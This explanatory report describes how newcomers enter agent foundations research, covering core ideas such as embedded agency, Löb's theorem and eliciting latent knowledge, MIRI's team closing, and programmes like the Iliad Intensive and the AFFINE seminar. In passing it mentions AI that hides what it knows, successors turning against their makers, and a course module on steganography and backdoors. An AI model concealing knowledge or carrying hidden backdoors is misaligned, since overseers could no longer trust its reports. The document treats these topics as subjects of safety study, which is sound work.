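# How newcomers enter agent foundations research

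## What agent foundations research is and what a newcomer has to learn

Agent foundations is theoretical research on agency, reasoning, goals and trust. An agent here is anything whose actions people can understand as directed towards a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a future AI system. Researchers ask what parts an agent must have, which systems will turn out to be agents, how those agents will behave, and which designs would tolerate their designers' mistakes. They work mainly by definition, argument and proof. Their questions overlap with old ones in philosophy, economics, mathematics and computer science, but the field developed within AI safety, and most of its work is motivated by the question of when people could justifiably trust an agent more capable than they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, introduced the name and dates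 its own focus on the subject to 2013.

Agent foundations researchers look for statements that hold for every system that fits a definition, including systems nobody has built. MATS, a ten-week research fellowship, describes the methods of its theory track as "largely paper, pen, and proof". Much other AI safety research consists of experiments on trained models. A team gives a language model a set of tasks, counts how often it misbehaves, changes the training and counts again. The results apply to that model and may not carry over to a later, more capable one. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen writes that people in most branches of engineering can reason precisely about situations they have never seen and design for them, but that people working on AI cannot yet do so.

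Theory may or may not be able to supply this, and the hope that it can rests on several bets that build on one another. Dovetail's *Our research agenda*, the plan of a small research group, lists three. The first is that the safety of an AI system depends largely on general properties of its architecture, such as how strongly it optimises. The second is that mathematics can uncover those properties efficiently, without exploring existing models. The third, which has the least support so far, is that the conclusions will apply in practice to the systems that society builds. Resolution, a nonprofit, launched in 2026 to pursue alignment theory on a large scale, where alignment means giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. It wrote at the time that none of the existing theory nonprofits had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier.

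### An agent inside the world it models

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the field's central difficulty. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he is not part of it. If he is unsure which game he is playing, he can consider every possible game, rule out those that conflict with what he sees, and press the buttons that score best in the rest. This is Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of learning from evidence. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works the same way and considers all computable environments. AIXI itself is uncomputable, because it has to be larger than anything it reasons about.

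Emmy, the second character, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so her head can't hold an accurate and detailed model of all of it. (A complete model would also have to contain Emmy, with the model inside her.) The true world is therefore not on her list of hypotheses, and she can't find it by ruling out the false ones. Several of the theorems that support Bayesian learning don't apply to her, because they assume that the truth is on the list. Every person and every physical computer is in Emmy's position, and there is no agreed account of what good reasoning is for such an agent.

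Demski and Garrabrant sort the consequences into four subproblems, with the warning that these are aspects of a single one:

- Decision theory: what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models: how an agent can model a world much bigger than itself.
- Robust delegation: how an agent can build a more intelligent successor that will not turn its intelligence against it.
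- Subsystem alignment: how an agent can avoid creating parts that work against the whole.

A puzzle from the same text shows what a result in this field looks like. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It can read its own source code and that of its tiny universe, and it decides by searching for proofs. If it finds a proof that the five pays more than the ten, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. With enough time to search, this agent always takes the five. This happens because the agent can prove the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If there were a proof of this statement, the agent would find it and take the five. The statement would then be true, including its second half, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical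 logic, says that if one can prove that a proof of a statement would imply its truth, then one can prove the statement. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it. Giving the agent more time to search does not fix the error, which was discovered without training a model.

*Embedded Agency* is a common first reading partly because it is so accessible. It is an informal survey of obstacles, with few formulas, and comes in a hand-drawn version and a longer text. One reader commented under the illustrated opening, *Embedded Agents*, that they now had "some understanding" of what MIRI's work in the area was about. Demski and Garrabrant first released the sequence, a series of linked posts, in 2018 and substantially updated all versions in August 2020. MIRI's page for it lists further reading in the order in which the topics come up. The wiki entry *Embedded Agency* on LessWrong, the forum where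 much of this research appears, calls the sequence the canonical explanation of the idea, though not a fully formalised agenda. Gillen still recommends it as the best way to understand the motives for his team's current projects. The sequence is less helpful on how much this research matters for AI safety as a whole. Engineering Safe AI's *Embedded Agency*, the notice for a session of a Cambridge talk series with the sequence as its reading, says that some people think the theory is key to important safety problems and others do not.

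### Four research programmes

Several research programmes start from difficulties like Emmy's, and four of them come up often in what newcomers study.

Infra-Bayesianism is part of the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's search for a mathematical theory of agents and alignment. The agenda builds on learning theory, which studies what a learner can be sure of learning from data. An infra-Bayesian agent uses sets of probability distributions as its hypotheses, leaving open whatever it cannot model, and plans for the worst distribution in a set. It therefore does not need a hypothesis that describes the true world exactly.

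Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before making its observations, even when another action looks better afterwards. Related research concerns tiling agents, which can justifiably trust successors or later versions of themselves that reason as they do. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) calls tiling his main research programme and frames its question more broadly as when one intelligence can trust another that it cannot predict in detail.

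The natural abstractions hypothesis, which John Wentworth has done the most to develop, is that many different minds arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. If it is right, an AI system that learned about the world by itself would have something close to the human concept of a tree or a person. Researchers could then look for that concept inside the system and state goals in terms of it.

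Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Suppose an AI guards a vault and a thief has tampered with the cameras. The owners see an untouched vault on the screen and want the AI to tell them what it has worked out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, posed the problem. Its researchers now look for a theoretically grounded way to explain what happens inside neural networks, so their work is closer to trained models than that of the other three programmes.

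### Why entry is hard

In *About this wiki*, Alex Altair describes agent foundations as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers have not yet agreed on basic concepts, problems and standards of progress. He writes that there are very few statements about the field that most researchers would accept without modification. Altair, who runs Dovetail, wrote the group's introduction to its agenda as a set of linked pages because he found a clear, linear outline so difficult to produce. A newcomer therefore has no textbook to work through in order. The problems also differ from those a mathematics student is used to, which usually come as a statement to prove. Dovetail warns that its problems "do not come with well-defined success criteria" and that the task itself is to find definitions that others will accept.

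There is no standard degree for agent foundations. According to MATS, strong candidates for its theory track have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory, and their background matters less than a demonstrated ability to do hard formal work. Sam Eisenstat, a longtime MIRI researcher, studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo and then worked at Google on the automatic construction of deep learning models, according to his MIRI biography. None of the usual degrees covers everything a researcher needs. Demski, who takes fellows through MATS, estimates an applicant's fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Someone with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or judge proofs, however strong their philosophy, and even a fine mathematician might need some philosophy to see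 which theorems are worth proving.

Jobs and teachers are also scarce. An undated ARC staff page lists five full-time researchers. According to Resolution, no large AI alignment organisation focused on theory before it did, and funders had money they were ready to spend, but there were too few experienced researchers to found new teams.

### The end of MIRI's team

For years, MIRI was the main employer in the field and the place where many of its researchers trained. That ended in the summer of 2024. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), dated 14 June, announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results soon enough, given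 how fast AI was progressing. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both.

The decision came after MIRI had begun to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, both at MIRI and across the field, was going far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that only an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research offered much hope. Lack of money does not explain the change, since MIRI's 2024 end-of-year update projects reserves of 16 million dollars, enough for just over two years.

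Demski wrote in August 2024 that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time that year on the decision process at MIRI, and then on grant applications and job searches. He had secured no funding and had opened a page where readers could support him directly, but he still meant to continue with agent foundations.

Two years later, part of the group reunited at Resolution. Gillen names himself, Demski, Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni as the members of a new team there that will carry on "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The money is for the whole organisation, and agent foundations is one of its several areas. Resolution was approaching 30 staff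 in August 2026, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Thread 445*.

Little of this is open to beginners yet. At its launch, Resolution said that it did not plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentorship, and that hiring experienced researchers might reduce the opportunities for everyone else. Gillen's later announcement is more hopeful. The team will first recruit other experienced researchers and "later" take interns and junior researchers, though he gives no date. He also thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally ranks efforts to delay or stop the race towards it above technical safety research, including his own.

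### What a newcomer needs

No single institution trains and pays newcomers, so they have to put together four things that MIRI used to provide.

Newcomers need graduate-level mathematics. Recruiters ask for mathematical maturity, meaning the ability to read, formulate and prove new statements at that level, and care less about which branch it comes from. Newcomers also need to learn the field's own ideas, which a mathematics degree doesn't cover and which are spread across more than a decade of forum posts and papers. Gillen suggests the papers in MIRI's 2017 technical research agenda as background, alongside *Embedded Agency*. They need a mentor, chiefly because the field lacks success criteria. Resolution's founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people learn to do it through long experience and intensive mentorship. Finally, they need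 funding that lasts longer than a short course, because theoretical results take time. MATS expects many of its theory fellows to still be refining their results after the programme ends.

A person can have some of these and lack the rest. A new mathematics PhD has the first but may never have heard of the second, and in August 2024 Demski had everything except the money. Six routes into the field, listed here from the most taught to the most independent, supply the four in different proportions. The Iliad Intensive is a taught course followed by a fellowship. In the AFFINE seminar, participants spend a month teaching one another. Kosoy sets beginners defined projects on infra-Bayesianism, MATS places fellows in the theory stream of a mentor such as Demski, and Dovetail pays beginners to work in a small group. The last route is a personal grant, where a newcomer studies alone and has to find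 any mentor without help.

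## The Iliad Intensive and Fellowship, a taught course followed by mentored research

The Iliad Intensive, a month of full-time classes on the mathematics of AI alignment, is the route most like a university course. It can lead to the Iliad Fellowship, about three months of research with a mentor. Of the four things a newcomer needs, the Intensive offers practice in mathematics and an introduction to the field's ideas, and the Fellowship adds a mentor and some money. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, runs both programmes. It also holds a conference series and is setting up an alignment journal.

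### Four weeks in London

The Intensive first ran in April 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. Iliad admitted 16 of 40 applicants. They had classes from 10am to 6pm, five days a week for four weeks. Lunch and an afternoon break left about 6.5 hours of learning a day, which the organisers consider close to the longest people can concentrate.

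The Intensive had 20 modules, one per day, and around 15 researchers from inside and outside Iliad prepared the materials. The organisers set no fixed daily timetable. They tried lectures, reading sessions, discussions, mathematical exercises and coding, and found that students liked exercises, coding and switching between activities. They describe the Intensive as similar to ARENA, a course in the engineering side of alignment research, but with more mathematics and less code.

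Each participant received $5,000 meant for travel and housing, along with office space and lunch and dinner on weekdays.

### How much of the course is agent foundations

Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released the curriculum on 11 May in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, partly so that others could study it on their own. By then the number of contributors had grown to about 20. The materials include lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions. They have 19 modules and a list of prerequisites, but no separate module for "AI Alignment: The Field", a day on the April timetable.

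| Cluster | Days | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | Introduction to alignment; alignment in practice; reward learning theory |
| Learning | 5 | Principles of learning; mysteries of deep learning; singular learning theory; training dynamics; data attribution |
| Abstractions, representations and interpretability | 4 | Machine-learning engineering; mechanistic interpretability; computational mechanics; abstractions and latents |
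| Agency | 4 | Reinforcement learning; idealised agency; agent foundations; world models |
| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | Debate; steganography and backdoors; worst-case interpretability |

Only one of the course's 19 days is called agent foundations. Counted more broadly, to include the days on idealised agency, world models, and abstractions and latents, the subject takes four days, or about a fifth of the course. Learning theory takes five days. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, takes four, counting the engineering day that prepares for it. The other six days cover alignment in general, reinforcement learning, reward learning, debate between AI systems, and hidden messages and backdoors.

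The days on agency follow on from the problems of Alexei and Emmy. On the idealised agency day, students prove theorems about AIXI, including one that its predictions about the consequences of the actions it takes converge to the truth. The proof assumes that the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses, so it does not cover Emmy. In the second half of the day, students learn which axioms an agent's preferences must satisfy so that the agent can be described as maximising expected utility, and what changes without one of those axioms.

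Iliad's summary of the agent foundations day lists six topics: coherence arguments, Löb's theorem, tiling agents, reasoning under logical uncertainty, functional and updateless decision theory, and the thermodynamics of optimisation. Each gets roughly an hour. Löb's theorem, familiar from the five-and-ten-dollar puzzle, is also an obstacle to safe self-modification. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove this only for statements it can already prove itself. It therefore cannot trust the successor's proofs in general, as it would need to if the successor were more capable.

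Students learn about natural abstractions in the interpretability cluster, through the theory of natural latents. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly, such as the temperature of a gas. It is natural if each part of the data is enough to work it out and if, once it is known, knowing one part doesn't help predict another. Temperature roughly fits, since a thermometer in either half of a box gives the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one half is little help in predicting their motion in the other. The students then study theorems on when two agents' latents must agree or translate into each other. The day on worst-case interpretability ends with ARC's work. Infra-Bayesianism is absent from the module summaries, so anyone interested in Kosoy's programme would have to learn it elsewhere.

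The course notes also discuss an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such an agent will pay to trade around the circle and end up where it began, with less money. The notes conclude that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function, a numerical score for every outcome. Specialists dispute this conclusion. One reader, who had written a post against it, objected in the comments that these trades count against circular preferences but do not show that an agent has to rank every pair of outcomes, as a utility function does. An agent can leave some pairs unranked and still avoid the losses, for instance by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Another commenter agreed that the objection was true and important, but thought the axioms were reasonable for many real tasks, such as making a profit, where the measure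 of success already ranks every outcome.

### An exercise from the reinforcement learning day

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Students could spend this day either following ARENA to write code for small grid worlds or proving the theory behind the algorithms. The theory includes an exact solution to the Bellman equation, which gives the long-run value of following a fixed policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state).

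A machine with two states is enough to show how it works. On a day when the machine works it earns 1, and there is a 10% chance that it will be broken the next day. On a day when it is broken it earns nothing, and there is a 50% chance that it will work the next day. A reward tomorrow counts for 0.9 of the same reward today. The value V of a state is the total reward that the owner can expect from then on, discounted in this way. It equals today's reward plus 0.9 times the expected value of tomorrow's state:

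V(working) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 × V(working) + 0.1 × V(broken)]

V(broken) = 0 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(working) + 0.5 × V(broken)]

With more states it is easier to write all the equations as one. Let V be the list of values, r the list of rewards, P the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and γ the discount, here 0.9. The equations then become V = r + γPV. Döring, Schmidt and Wille (2026), in *4. Exercise Sheet*, ask students at the University of Mannheim to verify this step. Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and so

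V = (I − γP)⁻¹r

This solution requires the matrix I − γP to have an inverse, which it does if the only list x satisfying x = γPx is all zeros. Each row of P consists of probabilities that add up to 1, so every entry of Px is a weighted average of the entries of x and cannot be larger in size than the largest of them. Since γ is 0.9, any x that satisfies the equation has a largest entry at most 0.9 times its own size, so that entry must be zero. The inverse therefore exists, and the machine's values are 8.59 when it works and 7.03 when it is broken.

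The owner can use these values to find a better policy. Suppose the owner can also buy an express repair, which costs 0.5 and is certain to have the machine working the next day. Buying it once and then returning to the old policy is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 8.59, or 7.23. This is more than 7.03, so the owner should switch to express repairs. Solving the equations again for the new policy gives 8.76 and 7.39. Under these values an ordinary repair is worth only 7.27, so no further change helps, and the new policy is the best available. This procedure is called policy iteration, and students on the theory side prove that it converges and how fast.

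According to lecture slides from LaBRI, a computer science laboratory in Bordeaux, solving the equations exactly takes too long when there are many states, and the method cannot find the best policy directly because the equation for the best policy is not linear. The usual alternative is to start from any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side of the equation, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ, so by Banach's theorem the guesses converge to the one true solution. For the machine, starting from zero, the error after 50 rounds is at most about 0.05.

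### How much mathematics an applicant needs

A student can follow that exercise with linear algebra, some probability and a little practice with proofs. For the whole course, Iliad lists deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science, and calls general mathematical maturity very valuable. Each module also has its own prerequisites. The general list does not include mathematical logic, the field to which Löb's theorem belongs.

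Iliad's stated selection criteria have narrowed. In April it looked mainly for mathematical expertise, usually from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, but also for research experience, general competence and motivation. *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026), published at the end of May, lists only "estimated mathematical strength" and does not mention the philosophical skill that Demski looks for.

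The organisers' replies to individual applicants suggest a lower bar than this wording does. One applicant, who was not a mathematics major, had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. Iliad replied that this would probably have been enough for the April cohort, but that it could not say how the standard would change. When a college student with no research or work experience asked what to put in a CV, the organisers suggested listing courses and any technical books they had read. They told another person that a physics degree with some proof-based mathematics would be enough, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could fill in the rest.

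These replies describe a time when the course was unusually easy to get into. Iliad had announced the April course only 17 days before applications closed, and 40% of applicants got in. An Iliad organiser later wrote that the Intensive seemed to be getting more competitive, but that this was hard to predict because the number of places was also growing quickly. At least one person has since reported being turned down for the September course. A decision on one Intensive does not determine the decision on another, so a rejected applicant can try again.

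A single application form covers all the programmes and takes about ten minutes. According to the first announcement, interviews would follow. One applicant mentioned questions about motivation, career plans and difficult mathematical concepts they had come across. Iliad has written letters of invitation in the past but does not offer visas, so applicants from abroad may want to check their visa position early.

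### From a six-week residency to the Fellowship

The Fellowship grew out of a pilot that Iliad ran with PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence. (PIBBSS's own summer fellowship is a different programme.) According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* (2025), the pilot was to last six weeks, from 5 January to 13 February 2026, in London. It paid between $6,000 and $15,000 depending on seniority. Residents were to work with a mentor and finish with a detailed research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to funders for another 6 to 24 months of funding.

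The call for residents listed 35 possible topics and marked 20 as more developed, meaning that a resident might join an existing team. Most of the marked topics concern learning theory, neural networks or reward learning. Universal agents and abstractions are also marked, but several other central topics in agent foundations are not, including embedded agency and decision theory, selection theorems, and tiling and delegation. A resident who chose decision theory would therefore have had more freedom than one who chose training dynamics, but less of an existing project to join.

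In February 2026, Iliad replaced the residency with two programmes (*Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*). The taught part became the Intensive, and the research part became a three-month Fellowship, to give fellows enough time to produce substantial results. The Fellowship's first cohort was due to run from June to August in collaboration with Principles of Intelligence.

The autumn Fellowship pays a travel and housing allowance of $6,000 a month for three months. Fellows still work towards a proposal, and *Iliad Fellowship*, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's job listing for the September cohort, mentions the same help in finding 6 to 24 months of further funding. The residency call described its mentors as established researchers in mathematics and alignment but named none, and the Fellowship announcements give neither the mentors' names nor their hours. Applicants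 who want to work on agent foundations should ask about both before accepting a place, because a mentor in singular learning theory may be of little help with tiling agents.

The Fellowship is much harder to enter than the Intensive. Iliad aims it mainly at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, physics and related fields. The job-board listing, which an AI wrote, wrongly gives a PhD or postdoc as a requirement. Iliad encourages people with substantial research experience to apply whatever their credentials. An Iliad organiser told a machine learning PhD graduate who asked about applying that it was hard to get a place without either substantial experience of research involving a lot of mathematics or a good showing in the Intensive first. The Intensive is the realistic choice for someone with a bachelor's degree and no publications.

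### More cohorts in autumn 2026

Iliad originally planned Intensives for April, June and August, and one Fellowship for the summer. By September it had announced three more Intensives and four more Fellowships.

| Start in 2026 | Intensive | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| April | London, four weeks | None |
| June | London, 6 June to 3 July | London, June to August |
| August | Berkeley, 10 to 28 August | None |
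| September | London, 7 September to 2 October | London, 7 September to 4 December |
| October | Berkeley, 5 to 30 October | London or San Francisco Bay Area, 11 weeks |
| November | London, 2 to 27 November | London or San Francisco Bay Area, to 5 February 2027 |
| December | None | London or San Francisco Bay Area, to 5 March 2027 |

Frequent start dates make it easier to move from the course to the research. Someone who finished the September Intensive on 2 October had until 19 October to apply for the December Fellowship, the only programme in the table with a deadline still ahead in early October. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Fellowship (Fall 2026)* lists pay for that round as $6,000 a month. Fellows in the September cohort could also drop in on the lectures of the Intensive that began the same day.

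Iliad (2026) explained the last three Fellowships by saying that "Timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon, so people should enter the field as early as possible. It also cited the number and quality of its applicants. The argument about timelines works best for research that can produce results quickly, and both Gillen and MIRI's leaders doubt that agent foundations will do so in time. A fellow who starts in December and then receives two years of funding would be working until early 2029. More fellows will also need more mentors, and Iliad has not explained where they will come from.

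The August course was shortened to three weeks and began right after ILIAD 2026, Iliad's third conference, at the same venue in Berkeley. At the conference, newcomers can meet researchers who might later become mentors or collaborators. Gietelink Oldenziel has announced another such meeting, Agent Foundations 2026, at Carnegie Mellon University.

### What participants and other teachers made of it

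The organisers published a short account of the April course alongside its materials. They report that participants generally liked the course, recommended it to others and thought it hard to find anything similar elsewhere. They also admit that the teaching was less consistent than they wanted and that not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. This is the organisers' own summary of feedback from at most 16 people at the end of the course. It is decent evidence that the month was worthwhile for most participants, but it cannot show whether any became researchers.

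Other teachers have started to use the materials, which is some outside evidence of their quality. One commenter put them on the recommended reading list for Dovetail's newest fellowship and wrote that people "really liked" them. The Iliad curriculum is also first among the suggested readings for the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course*, which Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto teaches in autumn 2026. That course covers the mathematics of AI safety in general, with one week on agency and decision theory. It is open to online students and has no formal prerequisites. Anyone who does not get into the Intensive can still work through much of its content, though without classmates, teachers or the stipend.

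Less information is available about the Fellowship. The first cohort was due to finish in August 2026, and Iliad does not appear to have published its results or the number of applicants. Fellows are supposed to leave with a proposal, so the most informative figure would be how many then found the 6 to 24 months of funding the programme aims for.

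## The AFFINE seminar, a month in which participants teach one another

Participants in the AFFINE seminar, a residential month on the alignment of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), learned mostly from one another, whereas Iliad's students have a set module for each day. The seminar concentrated on the field's ideas, one of the four things a newcomer needs. It also gave some access to mentors and covered living costs for the month, but participants needed little mathematics.

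### Thirty people in a Czech chateau

The first seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at a chateau in Hostačov, in the Czech countryside. Its founder, Mateusz Bagiński, had studied cognitive science, worked as a programmer and been a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. According to the organisers' account, *AFFINE a retrospective*, thirty people took part. Most had some background in science, engineering or mathematics, and their knowledge of alignment varied.

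Attendance was free. AFFINE offered accommodation and meals and had some money for travel, but it could not promise stipends. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), the organisers had asked for $179,520 on Manifund, a website where projects raise money in public. That sum included staff and preparation, and comes to about $6,000 for each of the thirty participants. By mid-February a private funder had agreed to cover it.

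The organisers looked for strong technical skills, broadly defined to include mathematics, philosophy, finance, founding companies and explaining science. They also wanted people who worked well in a group and would care about preventing human extinction if they thought it likely. Applicants needed no knowledge of AI safety. In the comments on *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, a forum version of the call for applications, someone asked how much technical knowledge they would need beyond a few terms of calculus. An organiser replied that they needed none, and that seeking the truth and learning fast mattered far more. The mathematical requirements are much lower than Iliad's.

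Richard Ngo, who later came as a mentor, doubted some of these criteria. He wrote that selecting for team players could rule out some of the most interesting candidates, and that people who want to save the world may be worse at open-ended theory. An organiser who goes by plex answered that the organisers only meant to keep out people who would block good conversation, and that they would accept selfish motives as long as everyone took the problem seriously. One rejected applicant, who had read a lot about alignment but done no research in it, complained that they had expected the seminar to start from zero. They had also left out a CV, so their rejection is weak evidence of the admission standard.

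After an influx of applications, Bagiński and Roberts announced on 15 April that people could also join remotely (*Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*). They expected online participants to spend 5 to 10 hours a week on streamed or recorded talks and on discussions, mostly on Saturdays. Online participants shared a chat server with the people at the chateau but did not get mentored projects. The retrospective covers only the month at the chateau, so it is hard to judge how useful the online version was.

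### Mentors and topics

The retrospective lists 19 permanent and temporary mentors, including Demski, Hänni and Kosoy. Only five of the twelve people AFFINE named in its call are on that list, so applying to a future seminar for the sake of one announced mentor is risky. AFFINE also promised in the call that there would be two full-time mentors on site, or one for every fifteen participants. These were Jonas Hallgren and Noa Hölzer, who goes by Ouro and came from the alignment group Orthogonal.

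The organisers describe a typical day, pieced together from several real ones. Ihor Kendiukhov gives a talk on problems with expected utility theory. Demski follows by video link with a classification of the forms of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it. There are questions about quantilisers and, in the evening, an argument about embeddedness, the problem Emmy faces in *Embedded Agency*.

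A quantiliser is a proposed answer to Goodhart's law. An ordinary maximiser takes the action with the highest score, which may be the very action whose score is most mistaken. A quantiliser starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top tenth by score. Suppose that one in a thousand ordinary actions is a disaster with a misleadingly high score. A maximiser might choose a disaster every time. Even if all the disasters are in the top tenth, they make up only 1% of it, so the quantiliser chooses one at most 1% of the time. However, it will usually miss the best action too.

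### How the peer teaching worked

Before the seminar, the organisers drafted a list of "learning outcomes", which were topics or concepts that had a good chance of being relevant to the alignment of superintelligence. A participant would choose one, read about it, think it over and discuss it with others. They would then teach it to somebody else, usually one to one but sometimes in a lecture or in writing.

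An app held the reading materials and helped people find one another. Participants marked the topics they were able and willing to explain, and anyone who wanted to learn about one could arrange a session. Mentors gave talks, ran workshops and advised participants individually. Talks and workshops took up four days of the week, and participants ran sessions they had proposed on two more.

One of the topics on offer was geometric rationality, a set of ideas by Scott Garrabrant. A participant explaining it might start with a coin toss that either triples the stake or loses it. Staking everything raises a player's average wealth by half with each toss, but after ten tosses the chance of having any money left is 1 in 1,024. If the player stakes only a quarter of their money each time, their wealth is multiplied by 1.5 after a win and by 0.75 after a loss. One win and one loss leave them 12.5%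 richer, and no other fraction gives a larger gain from that pair of results. A geometrically rational agent maximises this geometric average instead of the ordinary one. The listener might object that an ordinary utility maximiser would make the same bet if its utility were the logarithm of its money. The explainer then has to work out what geometric rationality adds, a question they might never have asked themselves while reading alone.

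The original plan was for participants to settle into stable groups of three to five in the second week. Linda Linsefors, who had run AI Safety Camp and also became a mentor, called this a mistake for a programme of this kind, and Plex agreed. Fixed groups suit people working on one project together, but AFFINE participants were collecting existing knowledge and needed to keep meeting others who had not heard it yet.

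The organisers wrote in their Manifund request that research shows that peer instruction produces "dramatically better retention" than traditional formats, but they named no studies. The seminar did not test the claim, because nobody examined the participants or taught a comparison group by lectures.

### Why the organisers did not want to judge output

The seminar relies on peer teaching partly because there are too few good mentors for every newcomer to have one. The organisers also think that having a mentor discourages people from setting their own direction. Anyone who understands a topic can teach it, so the supply of teachers grows with the number of participants. But participants can pass on only what someone present already understands, and a confident misunderstanding spreads just as easily. Mentors can correct only the misunderstandings they happen to hear.

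The organisers' other reason is that most programmes expect results within a few months. They argue that in a field that has not agreed on its concepts, a newcomer can reliably meet such a deadline only by adopting an existing framework too early and solving a problem within it. Funders and colleagues reward this work because it is easy to recognise, so newcomers who might have done useful work on the foundations end up with easier and less important problems. The organisers add that AI systems are getting better at these well-specified problems. AFFINE told its participants that it would not judge them by their output or by the number of concepts they learned.

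Several researchers had made similar arguments when they recommended the seminar to donors. Lucius Bushnaq wrote that graduates of MATS often seemed not to have heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, thought that most training programmes gave people no room to think about the core problems. Neither was a detached observer, since Bushnaq later became a mentor at the seminar and Benson-Tilsen had mentored Bagiński at PIBBSS.

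But if nobody judges output, it is harder to notice when someone is making no progress. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, warned that studying can be a way to avoid the problem. Linear algebra may be hard, he wrote, but at least the path is clear. His own pupils had either gone off to study or been distracted by tractable problems that mattered little. He thought the plan did not address the most important skill, which is to keep working on a confusion when there is no obvious next step.

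Bagiński replied that people who know the existing work can see which approaches fail and why. He said participants would learn the research skills mainly in an eleven-month fellowship after the seminar, and he did not expect most of them to succeed even then. Mayer still thought the seminar worth holding and came as a mentor. But the organisers were still trying to set up the fellowship after the seminar ended, so the first participants missed the part of the plan meant to answer Mayer's objection.

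### The halt halfway through

Participants did not believe they were free from judgement. The organisers write that people tried to work out what AFFINE secretly wanted and supply it. They had some reason to be suspicious, because AFFINE had announced in its call that, if it found the money, it would choose about ten of them for a year-long fellowship, partly by how well they had worked with others. Benson-Tilsen had also warned that asking people to present what they had learned might create pressure to publish. He suggested giving full credit to someone who presented a basic question they had kept thinking about, along with their reasons for rejecting the obvious answers.

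Halfway through the month, the organisers called everyone to a compulsory session and, as one participant remembers it, told them to stop putting far too much effort into presentable output and too little into alignment itself. The participant was very impressed and had never heard of organisers doing this at any other event.

The organisers say the solution was to state outright that participants were there for ambitious theory, not for experiments or for anything on which they could make significant headway in a month. They believe that people then thought more freely, though they admit that they cannot measure this. As evidence, they point to the number of whiteboards that participants filled and refilled instead of reading or writing papers. Full whiteboards are a sign of lively discussion, but they don't show that participants understood the problem any better.

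The organisers write that they "messed up a bunch" and plan several changes. The next seminar will have a clear mission from the start and a curriculum that opens with the hard problems and the failings of existing models. It will have fewer scheduled activities and a better organised app. Each participant will have a particular mentor, which brings back a little of the mentor-and-pupil arrangement that the organisers avoided in the first seminar.

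The organizers also changed their minds about the participants who wanted to work in governance or public communication. At first they thought that having such people at a theory seminar was a flaw. These participants later said the seminar was much more useful than the governance events they had attended, and AFFINE now plans to admit some people like them on purpose.

### What participants said a month later

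A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6. They rated its long-term effect on their productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in contact with 7.3 people from the seminar.

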